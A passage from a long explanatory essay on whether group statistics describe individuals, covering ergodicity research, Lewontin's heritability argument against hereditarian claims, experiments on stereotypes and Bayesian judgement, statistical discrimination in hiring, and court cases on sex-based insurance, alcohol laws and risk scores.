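Some writers use the term "ecological fallacy" more broadly. MATILDA's *Ecological fallacy*, a page on a Utrecht University website about research methods, describes a researcher who finds that about 1 per cent of teenagers had a panic attack in the past two weeks. She should not conclude that every teenager has a 1 per cent chance of an attack in any two weeks, because a few may have frequent attacks while most never have any. But 1 per cent is still a sensible forecast for a teenager she knows nothing else about. Her survey can't show how often attacks recur in one teenager's life,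 or what sets them off.

### Patterns across people and within them

Psychologists borrow a term from physics and call a process ergodic if the pattern across people matches the pattern within each person over time. This requires everyone to follow the same statistical model and the model to stay the same over time. Typing is not ergodic, since faster typists make fewer errors but each typist makes more errors when typing faster.

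In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) took the typing example from the psychologist Ellen Hamaker and looked for similar mismatches in real data. They used six samples of between 63 and 535 people, including patients with anxiety or depression and Dutch volunteers who kept diaries. Each person was measured dozens or hundreds of times. They calculated each person's own correlation over time, then calculated the correlation across people using one measurement from each person, and repeated the second calculation for many rounds of measurements.

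The table shows four of their nine comparisons. The spreads are standard deviations.

| Measures | Average correlation across people | Average correlation within a person | Spread between rounds | Spread between persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Good and bad mood, depressed patients | −0.26 | −0.33 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
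| Good and bad mood (calmer feelings), Dutch volunteers | −0.66 | −0.46 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Fisher and colleagues counted four of the nine comparisons in which the average correlations agreed. The correlations for individuals were always more spread out than those for the group, by a factor of 2.1 to 4. The researchers called even their best case "quite alarming", because only 68 per cent of individual correlations fell in the range where the group data would predict 99.7 per cent.

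That comparison is misleading. The spread between rounds shows how much the correlation for one set of people changes from one survey to the next, and it would shrink if the set were larger. It does not estimate how much people differ from each other. Treating it as if it did resembles confusing confidence intervals with prediction intervals in the dispute over violence risk scores.

The differences between people are more convincing evidence. With about 130 answers from each person, chance alone would give the correlations between depressed mood and worry a spread of roughly 0.07. The actual spread was 0.22, and it was still 0.21 after Fisher and colleagues removed the influence of earlier answers on later ones. The correlations ranged from −0.11 in one person to 0.89 in another. *Person, Population, Mechanism* points out that a few people showed a negative correlation between fear and avoidance,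 as if they were more likely to approach a situation when it frightened them.

Lamiell's objection that a correlation in a population isn't knowledge about any individual is stronger against explaining one person's behavior than it was against predicting job ratings. A therapist who assumes that a patient avoids things because of fear may be wrong about that patient, even if frightened people avoid more on average. A correlation between the patient's own fear and avoidance over time would be better evidence, but it wouldn't prove that fear is the cause, because a bad night's sleep could increase both.

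### How much does a mismatch matter?

Adolf and Fried replied in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* that researchers can sometimes draw conclusions about individuals without full ergodicity. The pattern across people can partly match the pattern within each person, and the match may become close once researchers account for how people differ. In the typing example, a researcher could take typists with the same usual speed and compare them on a day when some happen to be hurrying. Those who are hurrying would make more errors, just as each typist does when hurrying.

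Adolf and Fried also point out that a randomised trial can show a drug's effect on the average person, provided the effect is stable over time. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks group data are useless for treating patients. But if a drug reduces pain by 5 points on average, it might take 5 points off everyone's pain, or 10 points off half the patients' and none off the rest. A doctor can still reasonably prescribe the drug, then check whether it helps the patient.

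According to *Beyond the cross‐section*, a paper on why people fail to act on their intentions, current tests can detect violations of ergodicity but cannot confirm that a process is ergodic.

In the largest recent study, *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) analysed brain scans of more than 4,000 young people who pressed a button when an arrow appeared but had to hold back if a stop signal followed. In some brain networks, the relationship between activity and response time across people was the opposite of the relationship from trial to trial within a person. Part of this reversal could come from the slightly different measures of brain activity used in the two analyses. The analysis across people compared successful stops with ordinary trials, while the one within a person followed the signal from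 trial to trial.

### How many people does a group result describe?

An average can also describe a process that no individual goes through. Suppose each child goes from failing a reasoning test to passing it within a week, and the ages at which this happens are spread evenly between four and eight. The pass rate then rises steadily with age, by 25 percentage points a year, though no child improves gradually. Speelman and McGann (2013) warn in *How mean is the mean?* that psychologists who average people's results to find a mental mechanism may end up with one that nobody has.

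McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023), in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, counted how many participants fitted the claims in ten psychology publications, and found shares from 3 to 50 per cent. They had looked for papers whose claims did not fit most participants, so the figures do not show how common such papers are. They also surveyed 588 laypeople and 244 researchers. Depending on the group and the type of claim, between 73 and 88 per cent thought that claims like these were meant to describe most of a study's participants.

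One of the ten publications was their own. On average, participants judged someone who helped a stranger to be morally better than someone who helped a cousin. But when the helper had to choose between the two, participants thought worse of someone who chose the stranger than of someone who chose the cousin. About 51 per cent of participants made the first judgement and 55 per cent the second, but only about 30 per cent made both. We would expect 28 per cent to make both if the two judgements were unrelated, so we can learn little from the overall pattern about how any one person combines them.

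Some shares are low partly because the standard was strict. The 3 per cent is for a claim about the order of four relationships, and a participant who gave two of them the same rating did not count as a match. Noise can also lower the share. Suppose everyone truly fits a pattern of three comparisons, but each comparison comes out right only 70 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, only 34 per cent of people will appear to fit the whole pattern.

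McManus and colleagues tried to reduce noise in four further experiments, for example by letting people see all the stories before judging any of them. The share of people who fitted their pattern stayed between 17 and 27 per cent. This makes some kinds of noise a less likely explanation. Testing each person many times would be a better check, and McManus and colleagues recommend it to researchers who want to estimate how common a pattern is in a population.

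### Lewontin's seeds

Averages are no better at explaining why two groups differ. The best-known illustration comes from Richard Lewontin's 1970 article replying to the psychologist Arthur Jensen. Jensen had argued that genes probably account for part of the gap in average IQ between Black and white Americans, relying partly on evidence that IQ is highly heritable.

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a particular population that comes from genetic differences. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* calls it a common error to treat heritability as a property of the trait itself. The same trait can have a different heritability in a population whose members live in more varied conditions.

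Suppose a farmer sows two fields with genetically mixed wheat from the same sack. The soil is uniform within each field, but rich in one and poor in the other. The plants average 100 cm in the rich field and 80 cm in the poor one, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each. Within each field, all the variation in height is genetic, so heritability is 100 per cent. The 20 cm gap between the fields comes entirely from the soil, because both received the same mix of seeds.

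A second farmer might have two fields with identical soil and sow a taller variety in one and a shorter variety in the other. The averages, spreads and heritability could all be the same as on the first farm, but here the whole gap is genetic. Those figures would not be enough to tell which farm was which. A gap in averages therefore does not show what caused it, even when heritability within the groups is high. Lewontin later wrote, in a letter printed in The Harvard Crimson's *The Mail*, that even if genes explained all the variation in IQ among white Americans, this would not show whether they explain any of the gap between races.

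The same applies to Damore's memo. A sex difference of d = 0.41 in neuroticism could have a biological cause, a social one or both, so anyone who favours one of these explanations needs other evidence.

### The hereditarian reply

In *Between-group heritability and the status of hereditarianism as an evolutionary science*, Roseman and Bird define hereditarianism as the view that human groups have substantial evolved differences in thinking and behaviour, which resist environmental change and are a root cause of unequal social outcomes. Jensen called Lewontin's argument about heritability a straw man, according to UMass Boston's *Lewontin vs. Jensen debate*. Hereditarians can accept that heritability within groups proves nothing by itself and still think it makes some explanations of a gap less likely.

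Suppose two groups differ by one standard deviation (d = 1.0) on a trait with a heritability of 80 per cent in each. Environmental differences account for the other 20 per cent of the variance within each group, so their effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45 of the trait's. If the same kinds of environmental difference produced the whole gap, the two groups' average environments would have to be 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2, standard deviations apart. With a heritability of 50 per cent, they would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations apart.

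This is a reasonable argument against explaining a large gap by small differences in things that vary within both groups. It does not rule out large differences in those things, or a cause that affects everyone in one group and no one in the other, as the poor soil did. Environmental changes have had large effects on test scores. In many rich countries, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. That is one standard deviation in 50 years, which is too fast for genetic change to explain.

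In *Heritability within groups is uninformative about differences among groups*, Schraiber and Edge (2024) stress how hard it is to separate genetic from environmental causes of a gap without controlling or randomising either. Fuerst and Warne, in *When heritability within groups is informative about differences among groups*, call that title misleading. The calculation above shows that heritability can be informative if we also know how the groups' environments differ. But those environmental differences are usually in dispute too, so Fuerst and Warne's objection does little to help hereditarians establish the cause of a gap.

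Another hereditarian argument compares the parts of a test. *Genetic and environmental contributions to population group differences* uses data on twins to estimate the heritability of scores on puzzles from an intelligence test, and examines whether differences between individuals and differences between groups have the same mix of causes. If the gaps between groups are larger on the more heritable puzzles, that might seem to be evidence that genes contribute to the gaps.

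But the first farmer would find the same pattern. An accurate tape measure gives a heritability of 100 per cent and a d of 2.0 between the fields. A tape with a reliability of 50 per cent within each field gives a heritability of 50 per cent and a d of 1.4. The measure with the higher heritability shows the larger gap, although soil caused the whole gap. Researchers would have to rule out such differences in reliability before the pattern could count as evidence for genes.

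The farmer could settle the matter for wheat by sowing both kinds of seed in both soils, but no one can do that with people. Adoption comes closest, but adopted children keep their appearance, and other people may treat them differently because of it. Genetic data could help, though finding that the groups differ genetically would not be enough. Researchers would have to identify variants that directly affect the trait, show that they have similar effects in both groups, and find that their frequencies differ enough to account for the gap.

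### Accurate statistics in new conditions

Even a firmly established cause would not show what people could do in other conditions. In the exchange that UMass Boston summarises, Lewontin pointed out that a child's IQ might be changeable even if it normally stays the same. Jensen answered that he had never denied this.

The philosopher Jessie Munton made a more general argument in 2019. She distinguished between a statistic's accuracy and the range of circumstances to which we can project it. Someone who believes an accurate statistic usually has some idea, perhaps without noticing, of where else it would hold. If that idea is wrong, the person can draw false conclusions from the statistic. The first farmer can use the 80 cm average to predict next year's crop in the poor field, provided that the seeds and soil stay the same, but would be wrong to expect 80 cm from the same seeds in the rich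 field.

Munton's argument does not make every prediction from group statistics suspect. In the 1930 census, 16 per cent of Black Americans aged 10 and over were illiterate, compared with 3 per cent of white Americans. A publisher could have used those figures to estimate how many people in each group might buy a newspaper that year. But if a school board had used them to judge how well Black children could learn to read, it would have been applying them to children with better schooling than many of the adults in the census had received. If the board had then spent less on those children's schools, it would have helped keep the old figures accurate.

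## What happens when people judge individuals by group averages?

One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 post accepted that a perfect reasoner could treat race or sex as evidence, but didn't want real people to do so because they would do it badly. Experiments partly support this view. People do make mistakes with group averages, but they often give them too little weight rather than too much.

### When people know something about the person

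In 1980 the psychologist Anne Locksley and colleagues gave students short accounts of a man or a woman who had behaved assertively or passively. The students believed that men in general are more assertive than women. But when they read about someone behaving assertively, even on a single occasion, they rated a woman about as assertive as a man.

Later experiments mostly had similar results. Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard combined many of them in 1996, and *How and When Do Individuating Information and Social Category Information Influence Implicit Judgments* (Rubinstein and Jussim, 2025) reports the averages. Highly relevant facts about a person correlated at 0.71 (a d of about 2.0) with participants' judgments of that person. The person's group correlated at only 0.25 (a d of about 0.5) with those judgments, even when participants knew nothing else.

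*Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, an article from SPSP, an American association of psychologists, concludes that people apply stereotypes "approximately rationally". The averages don't establish that, because researchers wrote the descriptions and could make them as informative as they liked, while a real CV may reveal much less. People can also rely heavily on someone's behaviour and still give it the wrong weight. Suppose men and women differ in assertiveness by a d of 0.5, and one incident is as informative as a test with a reliability of 0.2. Estimates for a man and a woman who behaved identically should still differ by 0.4 standard deviations. If Locksley's students really saw no difference, they gave the group average too little weight.

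They may also have used the average without showing it, since "very assertive" can mean very assertive for a woman. Estimating height in feet and inches avoids this ambiguity. In 1990 Thomas Nelson, Monica Biernat and Melvin Manis asked people to estimate heights from photographs of men and women matched for height. Participants still judged the men to be taller, even when told about the matching and offered a prize for accuracy. The average for all men was correct, but it did not apply to the men in the photographs because they had been matched in height with the women.

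People should lean more on the group average when they have weaker evidence about the person. *In search of gender bias in evaluations and trait inferences* tested whether they do by making the facts about a person less informative, and found that gender did not influence participants any more than before.

A stereotype can also change what people think the facts are. Kunda and Sherman-Williams (1993), in *Stereotypes and the construal of individuating information*, told participants that a housewife or a construction worker had hit someone who annoyed them. Participants judged the construction worker to be more aggressive, but the difference disappeared when the description made clear what had happened. Apparently, they had guessed that the construction worker hit harder. That guess may be reasonable, but people make a mistake if they treat it as a known fact and then adjust their opinion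 again because the person works in construction, since this counts the same average twice.

To look for stereotypes that people don't report, some psychologists time how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories. *A Theory of Reliance on Individuating Information and Stereotypes in Implicit Judgments* (Rubinstein, Jussim and colleagues, 2022) found that racial stereotypes about two individuals reversed on such a test after participants read facts that contradicted them. Earlier studies found that gender stereotypes are more likely to persist.

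Participants' associations with a racial group did not noticeably change after they read about people who contradicted a stereotype of it, even when they read about eight of them. That isn't necessarily irrational, because eight people picked by a researcher provide almost no evidence about the average of millions. The associations were also measured by how quickly participants sorted items, which doesn't show whom they would hire.

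### Condemning a judgement and then making it

Suppose a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and there is a 70 per cent chance that the man is the doctor. If doctors are nine times as likely as nurses to have performed surgery, learning that the man has performed surgery raises the chance that he is the doctor to 95 per cent. Learning this about the woman instead raises her chance to only 79 per cent. The same evidence would make them equally likely to be the doctor only if nurses never performed surgery.

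Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and 93 per cent said that the two were equally likely to be doctors. The participants then rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent it was for someone to say that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The average rating was 2.3 on scales from 1 to 7. In another study, participants could share 30 cents with someone who had said this. They gave 4 cents on average, compared with 10 cents for someone who had said "equally likely".

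A further 896 people estimated probabilities for a doctor and a nurse at the same hospital. Before learning what either had done, they gave the man a 69 per cent chance of being the doctor and the woman a 30 per cent chance. Those who learned that the man had performed surgery raised their estimate for him to 86 per cent, and those who learned that the woman had done so raised their estimate for her to 78 per cent. Learning about the surgery cut the gap from 39 percentage points to 8. Applying Bayes' rule to participants' own estimates gives 88 per cent for the man and 72 per cent for the woman, so the gap should have been about twice as large.

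In the last study, 348 people did both tasks. They gave a man who had talked to air traffic control a 90 per cent chance of being the pilot, and a woman who had done the same a 68 per cent chance. Then 79 per cent of them said that a man and a woman who had performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors, and they rated the person who disagreed at 3.3 out of 7. The participants who rated that person most harshly had also thought the man more likely to be the pilot, giving him an estimated 92 per cent chance and the woman 81 per cent.

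Some of these people were consistent. In the hospital study, up to 41 per cent believed that only doctors perform surgery, which makes "equally likely" the right answer, but that is far fewer than 93 per cent. Cao and colleagues suggest that the two responses could also be consistent because the remark is evidence about the speaker, and participants may have thought that more sexists than statisticians would make it. Edith had the same difficulty with colleagues who agreed with Damore, because she could not tell why they agreed.

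The disapproval also depended on the job. When the question was about butchers, firefighters or construction workers, at least a third of participants agreed that the man was more likely to be one, and they rated the person who said so close to neutral.

### Seeing what the group leads us to expect

It is hard to tell from most real decisions whether people misuse an average, have the wrong average in mind or dislike the group. Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023), in *Seeing What Is Representative*, ruled out the last two possibilities by inventing the groups and keeping their distributions on the screen throughout. They asked 241 people to guess the "values" of fictitious people from a green group that averaged 40 and an orange group that averaged 60, each with a standard deviation of 10.

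In the main version, participants learned which group a person belonged to and then saw a grid of 100 dots for a quarter of a second, too briefly to count them. The number of black dots was the person's value. Each participant made 75 guesses and learned the right answer after each one. More accurate guesses gave them a better chance of winning $20.

The table compares the average guesses for a green person and an orange person who each have a value of 50. The gaps come from the lines that Esponda and colleagues fitted to the second half of the guesses.

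| Version | Gap between the two guesses |
|---|---|
| Group first, then dots | 7.1 |
| Dots first, then group | 3.9 |
| Participants know of only one group | 2.0 |
| Dots only | 0.6 |
| Best possible use of both | 8.8 |

In the main version, participants made two mistakes that had opposite effects on the gap between their guesses for the two groups. They narrowed it by giving the group average a weight of about 0.18, when the best weight was about 0.44 because they read the dots so imprecisely. They widened it by misreading the dots, which made their guesses on average 1.7 points too low for green people and 1.8 points too high for orange people. The resulting gap of 7.1 points was close to the ideal 8.8, but about half of it came from the misreading.

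Correcting the misreading would have halved the gap without making the guesses less accurate. Also giving the group average its proper weight would have made the guesses about 25 per cent more accurate, but would have more than doubled the remaining gap. So people who use averages badly do not always discriminate more than people who use them well.

The misreading mostly disappeared with practice when participants saw the dots before learning the group. An employer could try having recruiters assess a work sample before they learn who produced it. Hiding the group altogether almost removed the gap and reduced accuracy only slightly, because knowing the group had helped participants so little.

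The misreading also disappeared when participants knew of only one group, but this would be hard to reproduce in hiring, because a recruiter who reads only women's applications still knows about the other group. Esponda and colleagues cite an experiment by Iris Bohnet and others in which people relied more on group stereotypes when they assessed candidates separately than when they compared them side by side.

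### From a minority to nearly everyone

The participants in the dots experiment could see accurate distributions. Most people instead hear about groups in sentences such as "women are anxious", which give no numbers. Linguists call such sentences generics.

In 2010 Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman tested how people understand generic statements about invented animals. Participants often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" as true when only 10 or 30 per cent of lorches had them. But participants who were told only that "Lorches have purple feathers" took it to mean that nearly all lorches did. People were also more likely to accept a generic statement if the feature was dangerous or distinctive.

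A true observation can therefore become a false belief in two steps, without anybody lying. Suppose we call someone highly anxious if they score higher on neuroticism than 90 per cent of men. At Lippa's d of 0.41, about 19 per cent of women are highly anxious, compared with 10 per cent of men. One person might think this is enough to say "women are highly anxious", and a listener might take that to mean nearly all women are. Lorches are not people, and listeners who have met many women may be harder to mislead. The effect is probably stronger for groups the listener has never met.

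### When people have the wrong average

In 2019 the economists Aislinn Bohren, Kareem Haggag, Alex Imas and Devin Pope argued that researchers should separate accurate statistical discrimination from inaccurate statistical discrimination, in which people rely on false beliefs about a group. They found that studies of discrimination rarely did so.

Suppose an employer uses a test with a reliability of 0.5 on two groups whose averages differ by 5 points. Accurate estimates for two applicants with the same score, one from each group, differ by 2.5 points. If the employer thinks the averages differ by 10 points, the estimates will differ by 5.

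An economist who knows the true averages might conclude that the employer dislikes the lower-scoring group, because accurate statistical discrimination explains only half of the 5-point difference. To test whether the rest comes from dislike or a false belief, the economist could ask what the employer believes the averages are, or supply the correct ones. Correct figures should halve the difference if the employer held a false belief, but would have little effect if the cause is dislike.

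*Discrimination Without Reason* (Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel, 2022), an earlier version of the dots study, lists examples of such false beliefs. In one experiment, Jewish Israelis mistrusted men of Eastern origin because of a mistaken stereotype. In another, people wrongly expected attractive workers to be more productive and paid them more. Bohren and colleagues found discrimination against Americans that came partly from false beliefs. They and other researchers also found that accurate statistics reduced or removed this kind of discrimination. This is a good reason to publish accurate averages, even for people who would prefer that nobody used them.

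### A personality test in 1,363 shops

*Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, working paper 2004, final version 2008) examines whether better information about applicants hurts a group that scores lower on average. It studies an American retail company whose store managers had hired people after a paper application and an interview. Between June 1999 and June 2000, the company's 1,363 shops began to use a computerised application with a 100-question personality test. Because shops switched at different times, Autor and Scarborough could compare those that had the test with those that did not yet.

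On average, Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on the test than white applicants, and Hispanic applicants scored 0.12 lower. Yet using the test did not change the racial mix of the people hired. Workers hired with the test stayed 10 to 12 per cent longer, with similar gains for minority and white workers.

For example, suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for 200 jobs. True ability averages 50 in one group and 55 in the other, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. The employer estimates each person's ability by combining their results with the correct average for their group. If the employer uses only interviews, with a reliability of 0.5, it hires 43 people from the lower group and 157 from the higher. If adding a test raises the reliability of the combined evidence to 0.9, it hires 56 and 144. The people hired from each group are also about 4 points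 more able, on average, than those hired using interviews alone.

The lower group gains jobs because the employer now gives its average less weight. The gap between groups was much smaller in the shops than in this example, so any such shift would have been hard to detect. But an accurate test would have reduced minority hiring if managers had previously overestimated minority applicants, and increased it if they had underestimated them.

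Autor and Scarborough think the most plausible explanation is that both the interviews and the test were unbiased. They measured productivity by how long workers stayed, which is reasonable for shops where half left within 99 days but doesn't show how well people worked while they were there. The new system also warned managers about problems such as a criminal record, so the personality test may not account for all of the improvement.

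### Hiding criminal records

Many American states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Supporters hoped these laws would help black men, who are more likely to have a record. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such laws took effect.

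Employers who asked about criminal records were 63 per cent more likely to call back an applicant without one. J-PAL's summary *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* reports that before "ban the box" laws stopped these employers from asking, their white applicants got 7 per cent more callbacks than similar black applicants. After the employers removed the question, the gap was 43 per cent. Employers who could no longer see records seem to have used race to guess who had one. Black men without a record were most clearly harmed, because they could no longer show that they didn't have one.

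The guesses also seem to have been very inaccurate. Suppose employers cared about a hidden record as much as they did about a visible one, and reduced callbacks in proportion to the chance that an applicant had one. Even if they thought no white applicant had a record, they would have had to believe that about 65 per cent of black applicants did to produce the increase from 7 to 43 per cent. Agan and Starr likewise concluded that employers probably overestimated the racial difference in convictions.

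In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, a summary for policymakers, Agan and Starr call ban-the-box laws "counterproductive" on their own for reducing racial disparity in employment. Their conclusion is based on callbacks to fictitious applicants. The Washington Examiner described two early studies of real workers with different results. Jennifer Doleac found that black and Hispanic men without college degrees became less likely to have a job, while Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger found that the laws helped low-skilled African American workers.

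Hiding facts about individuals can make people rely more on group averages if they can still tell which group someone belongs to. In the dots experiment, participants who did not know the group could not use its average. But employers who could no longer see criminal records could still infer an applicant's race from his name, and they relied more on the group average because they had less other evidence.

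### Beliefs that create their own evidence

A false belief about a group can become true because employers act on it. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed how in a 1993 model. In a version of this model, two groups of 100 workers are exactly alike. Each worker can train for a job worth £10,000 more than the alternative. The cost of training varies evenly across workers, from almost nothing to £10,000.

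The employer can't see who has trained, so it relies on interviews, which are imperfect. Of the workers who have trained, 30 per cent clearly pass and 70 per cent give an unclear result. Of those who haven't, 80 per cent clearly fail and 20 per cent give an unclear result. The employer hires everyone who passes and rejects everyone who fails. Mistakes are expensive, so the employer hires a worker with an unclear result only if the chance that the worker has trained is at least 75 per cent.

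Suppose the employer believes, for no good reason, that most workers in the first group train and few in the second do. The employer will then hire workers with unclear results from the first group but not from the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the job without training | 20% | 0% |
| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 30% |
| Value of training to a worker | £8,000 | £3,000 |
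| Workers who train | 80 | 30 |
| Workers with unclear results | 60 | 35 |
| Share of these who have trained | 93% | 60% |

Workers train if training costs them less than it is worth to them, so 80 train in the first group and only 30 in the second. The employer's records now support the original belief. Only 60 per cent of second-group workers with unclear results have trained, so the employer is right to reject them. Yet if the employer had started with the opposite belief, the outcomes for the two groups would have been reversed. The gap in Lundberg and Startz's model arose because the test was less reliable for one group, but here the interview is equally informative about both.

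Judging people by individual information instead of the group average would solve the problem if that information were good enough. If interviews showed perfectly who had trained, the employer would not need to rely on beliefs about either group, and members of both groups would have the same reason to train.

Requiring equal results may not solve the problem. Suppose a law makes the employer hire 84 per cent of each group, the share it already hires from the first. To reach that share in the second group, it has to hire many workers who clearly failed the interview. Training then makes less difference to whether a worker in that group is hired, so the number who train falls from 30 to 20. Coate and Loury showed that such a policy can either end the employer's belief or entrench it.

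This is only a model, but Dylan Glover, Amanda Pallais and William Pariente found something similar among cashiers in French supermarkets in 2017. Minority cashiers were absent more often and scanned items more slowly when they worked under managers who had shown more bias on a reaction-time test. Minority and majority cashiers performed equally well on average, but minority cashiers did better on days with unbiased managers, which the overall averages could not show.

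## Is it unfair to judge a person by an accurate group average?

It is easy to criticise an employer who has the wrong average in mind, or whose own decisions produced the gap, but harder to say what is wrong with using an accurate average. Judges have decided several cases of this second kind without settling on one principle.

### The sins of the 2 per cent

In the early 1970s Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended the law as a road-safety measure. Police had arrested about 2 per cent of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18 per cent of women, a ratio of 11 to one.

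In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 but men only at 21. The majority held that a law treating the sexes differently must serve an important purpose and be substantially related to it. They accepted that road safety was important enough, but because only 2 per cent of men aged 18 to 20 had been arrested for drunk driving, they found the fit between being male and driving drunk "unduly tenuous".

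Justice William Rehnquist replied in dissent that the question in treating men and women differently was whether the men's arrest rate was sufficiently higher than the women's, not whether it was low. Police had arrested only about 1 per cent of the whole age group, so a low arrest rate would be an even stronger objection to banning sales to everyone aged 18 to 20, which would treat the sexes alike.

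He was right that these are separate questions. Assuming equal numbers of young men and women, about 92 per cent of the people arrested were men, so a ban on men covered most of the offenders. But 98 per cent of the men it restricted had not been arrested. Justice John Paul Stevens, who voted with the majority, objected to "visiting the sins of the 2% on the 98%". A ban on everyone under 21 would also restrict many innocent people, but it would restrict everyone for the same three years of their lives.

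The majority also doubted the figures, suspecting that police arrested reckless young men but escorted reckless young women home. In a roadside survey in Oklahoma City, 14.6 per cent of male drivers under 20 had alcohol in their blood, compared with 11.5 per cent of female drivers. Men still outnumbered women by about 4.5 to 1 among those with alcohol in their blood, mainly because 78 per cent of the drivers were male. The survey counted even small amounts of alcohol, so the gap may have been larger among very drunk drivers.

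The justices' most general argument, which doesn't depend on any of these numbers, was that if accurate statistics were enough to justify a law, a state could favour Jews and Italian Catholics in its alcohol laws. Studies regularly found the least problem drinking in those two groups. Anyone who would reject such a law already believes that accurate statistics are sometimes not enough to justify treating groups differently.

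### Pensions and car insurance

Two years later, in Manhart, the U.S. Supreme Court considered an average that nobody disputed. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made women pay 14.84 per cent more into its pension fund than comparable men, because women on average live longer and so collect more years of pension. The Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex. The justices ruled against the department, reasoning that many of the women would not live as long as the average man, and that even a true generalisation is no reason to disadvantage someone it doesn't fit.

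Chief Justice Warren Burger objected that nobody can know in advance which women will die early. Although a woman can disprove the claim that she is too weak for heavy labour, she can't prove at 40 that she will die at 70. His objection exposes a weakness in the majority's reasoning, because the department's figures concerned risk. A house that never burns down may still have been a fire risk, and in the same way a woman who dies young may have had a better chance of reaching 90 than a similar man.

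A federal court in Oregon had made a related mistake in 1975, when it found that only 16 per cent of women outlive their male counterparts. The court probably got this figure by subtracting an 84 per cent overlap between men's and women's ages at death from 100. Even with that much overlap, a randomly chosen woman would outlive a randomly chosen man about 61 times in 100 if ages at death followed normal curves of equal width.

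The majority in Manhart had a better argument, that insurance always makes some people subsidise others. Healthy workers help pay for the medical care of the sick, and unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of the married. Actuaries could probably find differences in life expectancy between races too, but Congress had ruled out charging by race or by sex. On this view the issue is who should bear the cost, which was modest in this case. The department had about 10,000 male and 2,000 female employees. If they all earned the same, a single rate that raised the same total would have cost the men about 2.5 per cent more and the women about 11 per cent less.

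The ruling covered only employers' own pension funds. An employer could still set aside equal sums for men and women and let them buy pensions from insurance companies, which could charge the two sexes different prices. Burger found this nearly contradictory.

A 2004 European Union directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let member states make exceptions where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the European Court of Justice declared those exceptions invalid from 21 December 2012. It ruled on the narrow ground that the directive itself assumed that men and women were in comparable situations, so an exception with no time limit defeated the directive's purpose.

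Juliane Kokott, the court's Advocate General, had given a broader reason in her advice to the judges. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that she said an insurer may not use sex as "a kind of substitute criterion" for other features, such as smoking, drinking and sport habits, which differ between people of the same sex. The insurers' federation answered that the price differences rested on solid actuarial evidence, and warned that some customers would pay more, according to JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011).

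Kokott's reason is strongest where insurers can measure the habit itself. In the Oklahoma evidence, young men drove about 50% more miles a year than young women, so an insurer who charges by the mile can allow for that difference without asking anyone's sex. But sex may still predict accidents among people who drive the same distance, and then the objection has to be about fairness. Kokott made that objection too. She compared charging by sex to charging by skin colour for the risk of skin cancer, which she thought plainly unacceptable in the EU.

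### A risk score in a criminal sentence

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court treated accuracy as a reason to allow a risk score to take sex into account. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A program called COMPAS compared information about him with data on other offenders and rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned this rating when refusing him probation. Loomis argued that he had a right to an individualised sentence and that the score should not have used his sex.

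The justices allowed judges to consider such scores but not to treat them as decisive. They noted that the state's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with the program in about 10 per cent of cases. The law professor Christopher Slobogin, quoted in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, doubted that judges could follow this instruction, since a high score makes a lenient sentence much less likely if all else is equal. That is certainly true in a close case. If a judge would have granted probation after a low score and refuses it after a high one, the score decided the matter, however many other reasons the judge lists. (The judge in this case said that Loomis would have received the same sentence without it.)

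The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned that because men reoffend more often than women on average, a program that ignored sex would misjudge both. Loomis cited the Oklahoma beer case, but the justices set it aside because it was decided on equal protection grounds and he had claimed a violation of due process instead. They also found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's sex.

The court did not know how COMPAS used sex, because the program's maker kept the method secret. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, which would give a man a higher score than a woman with the same record. The state said the program ranked men against men and women against women. If men have higher raw scores on average, that method would rank a woman higher than a man with the same raw score, because a raw score that is ordinary among men is high among women. The court's argument about accuracy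 supports the method Loomis described, but it supports the state's version only if judges know that a high score means a lower risk for a woman than for a man.

### Is all evidence about people statistical?

An example makes the philosophical arguments easier to compare. Nora and Ruth have each scored 60 on the university's test, which has a reliability of 0.5, and the university has one place left. Nora belongs to the group that averages 50 and Ruth to the group that averages 55. By Kelley's equation, the best estimates of their abilities are 55 for Nora and 57.5 for Ruth, and Ruth has about a 64 per cent chance of being the more able. Would it be unfair to give Ruth the place for that reason?

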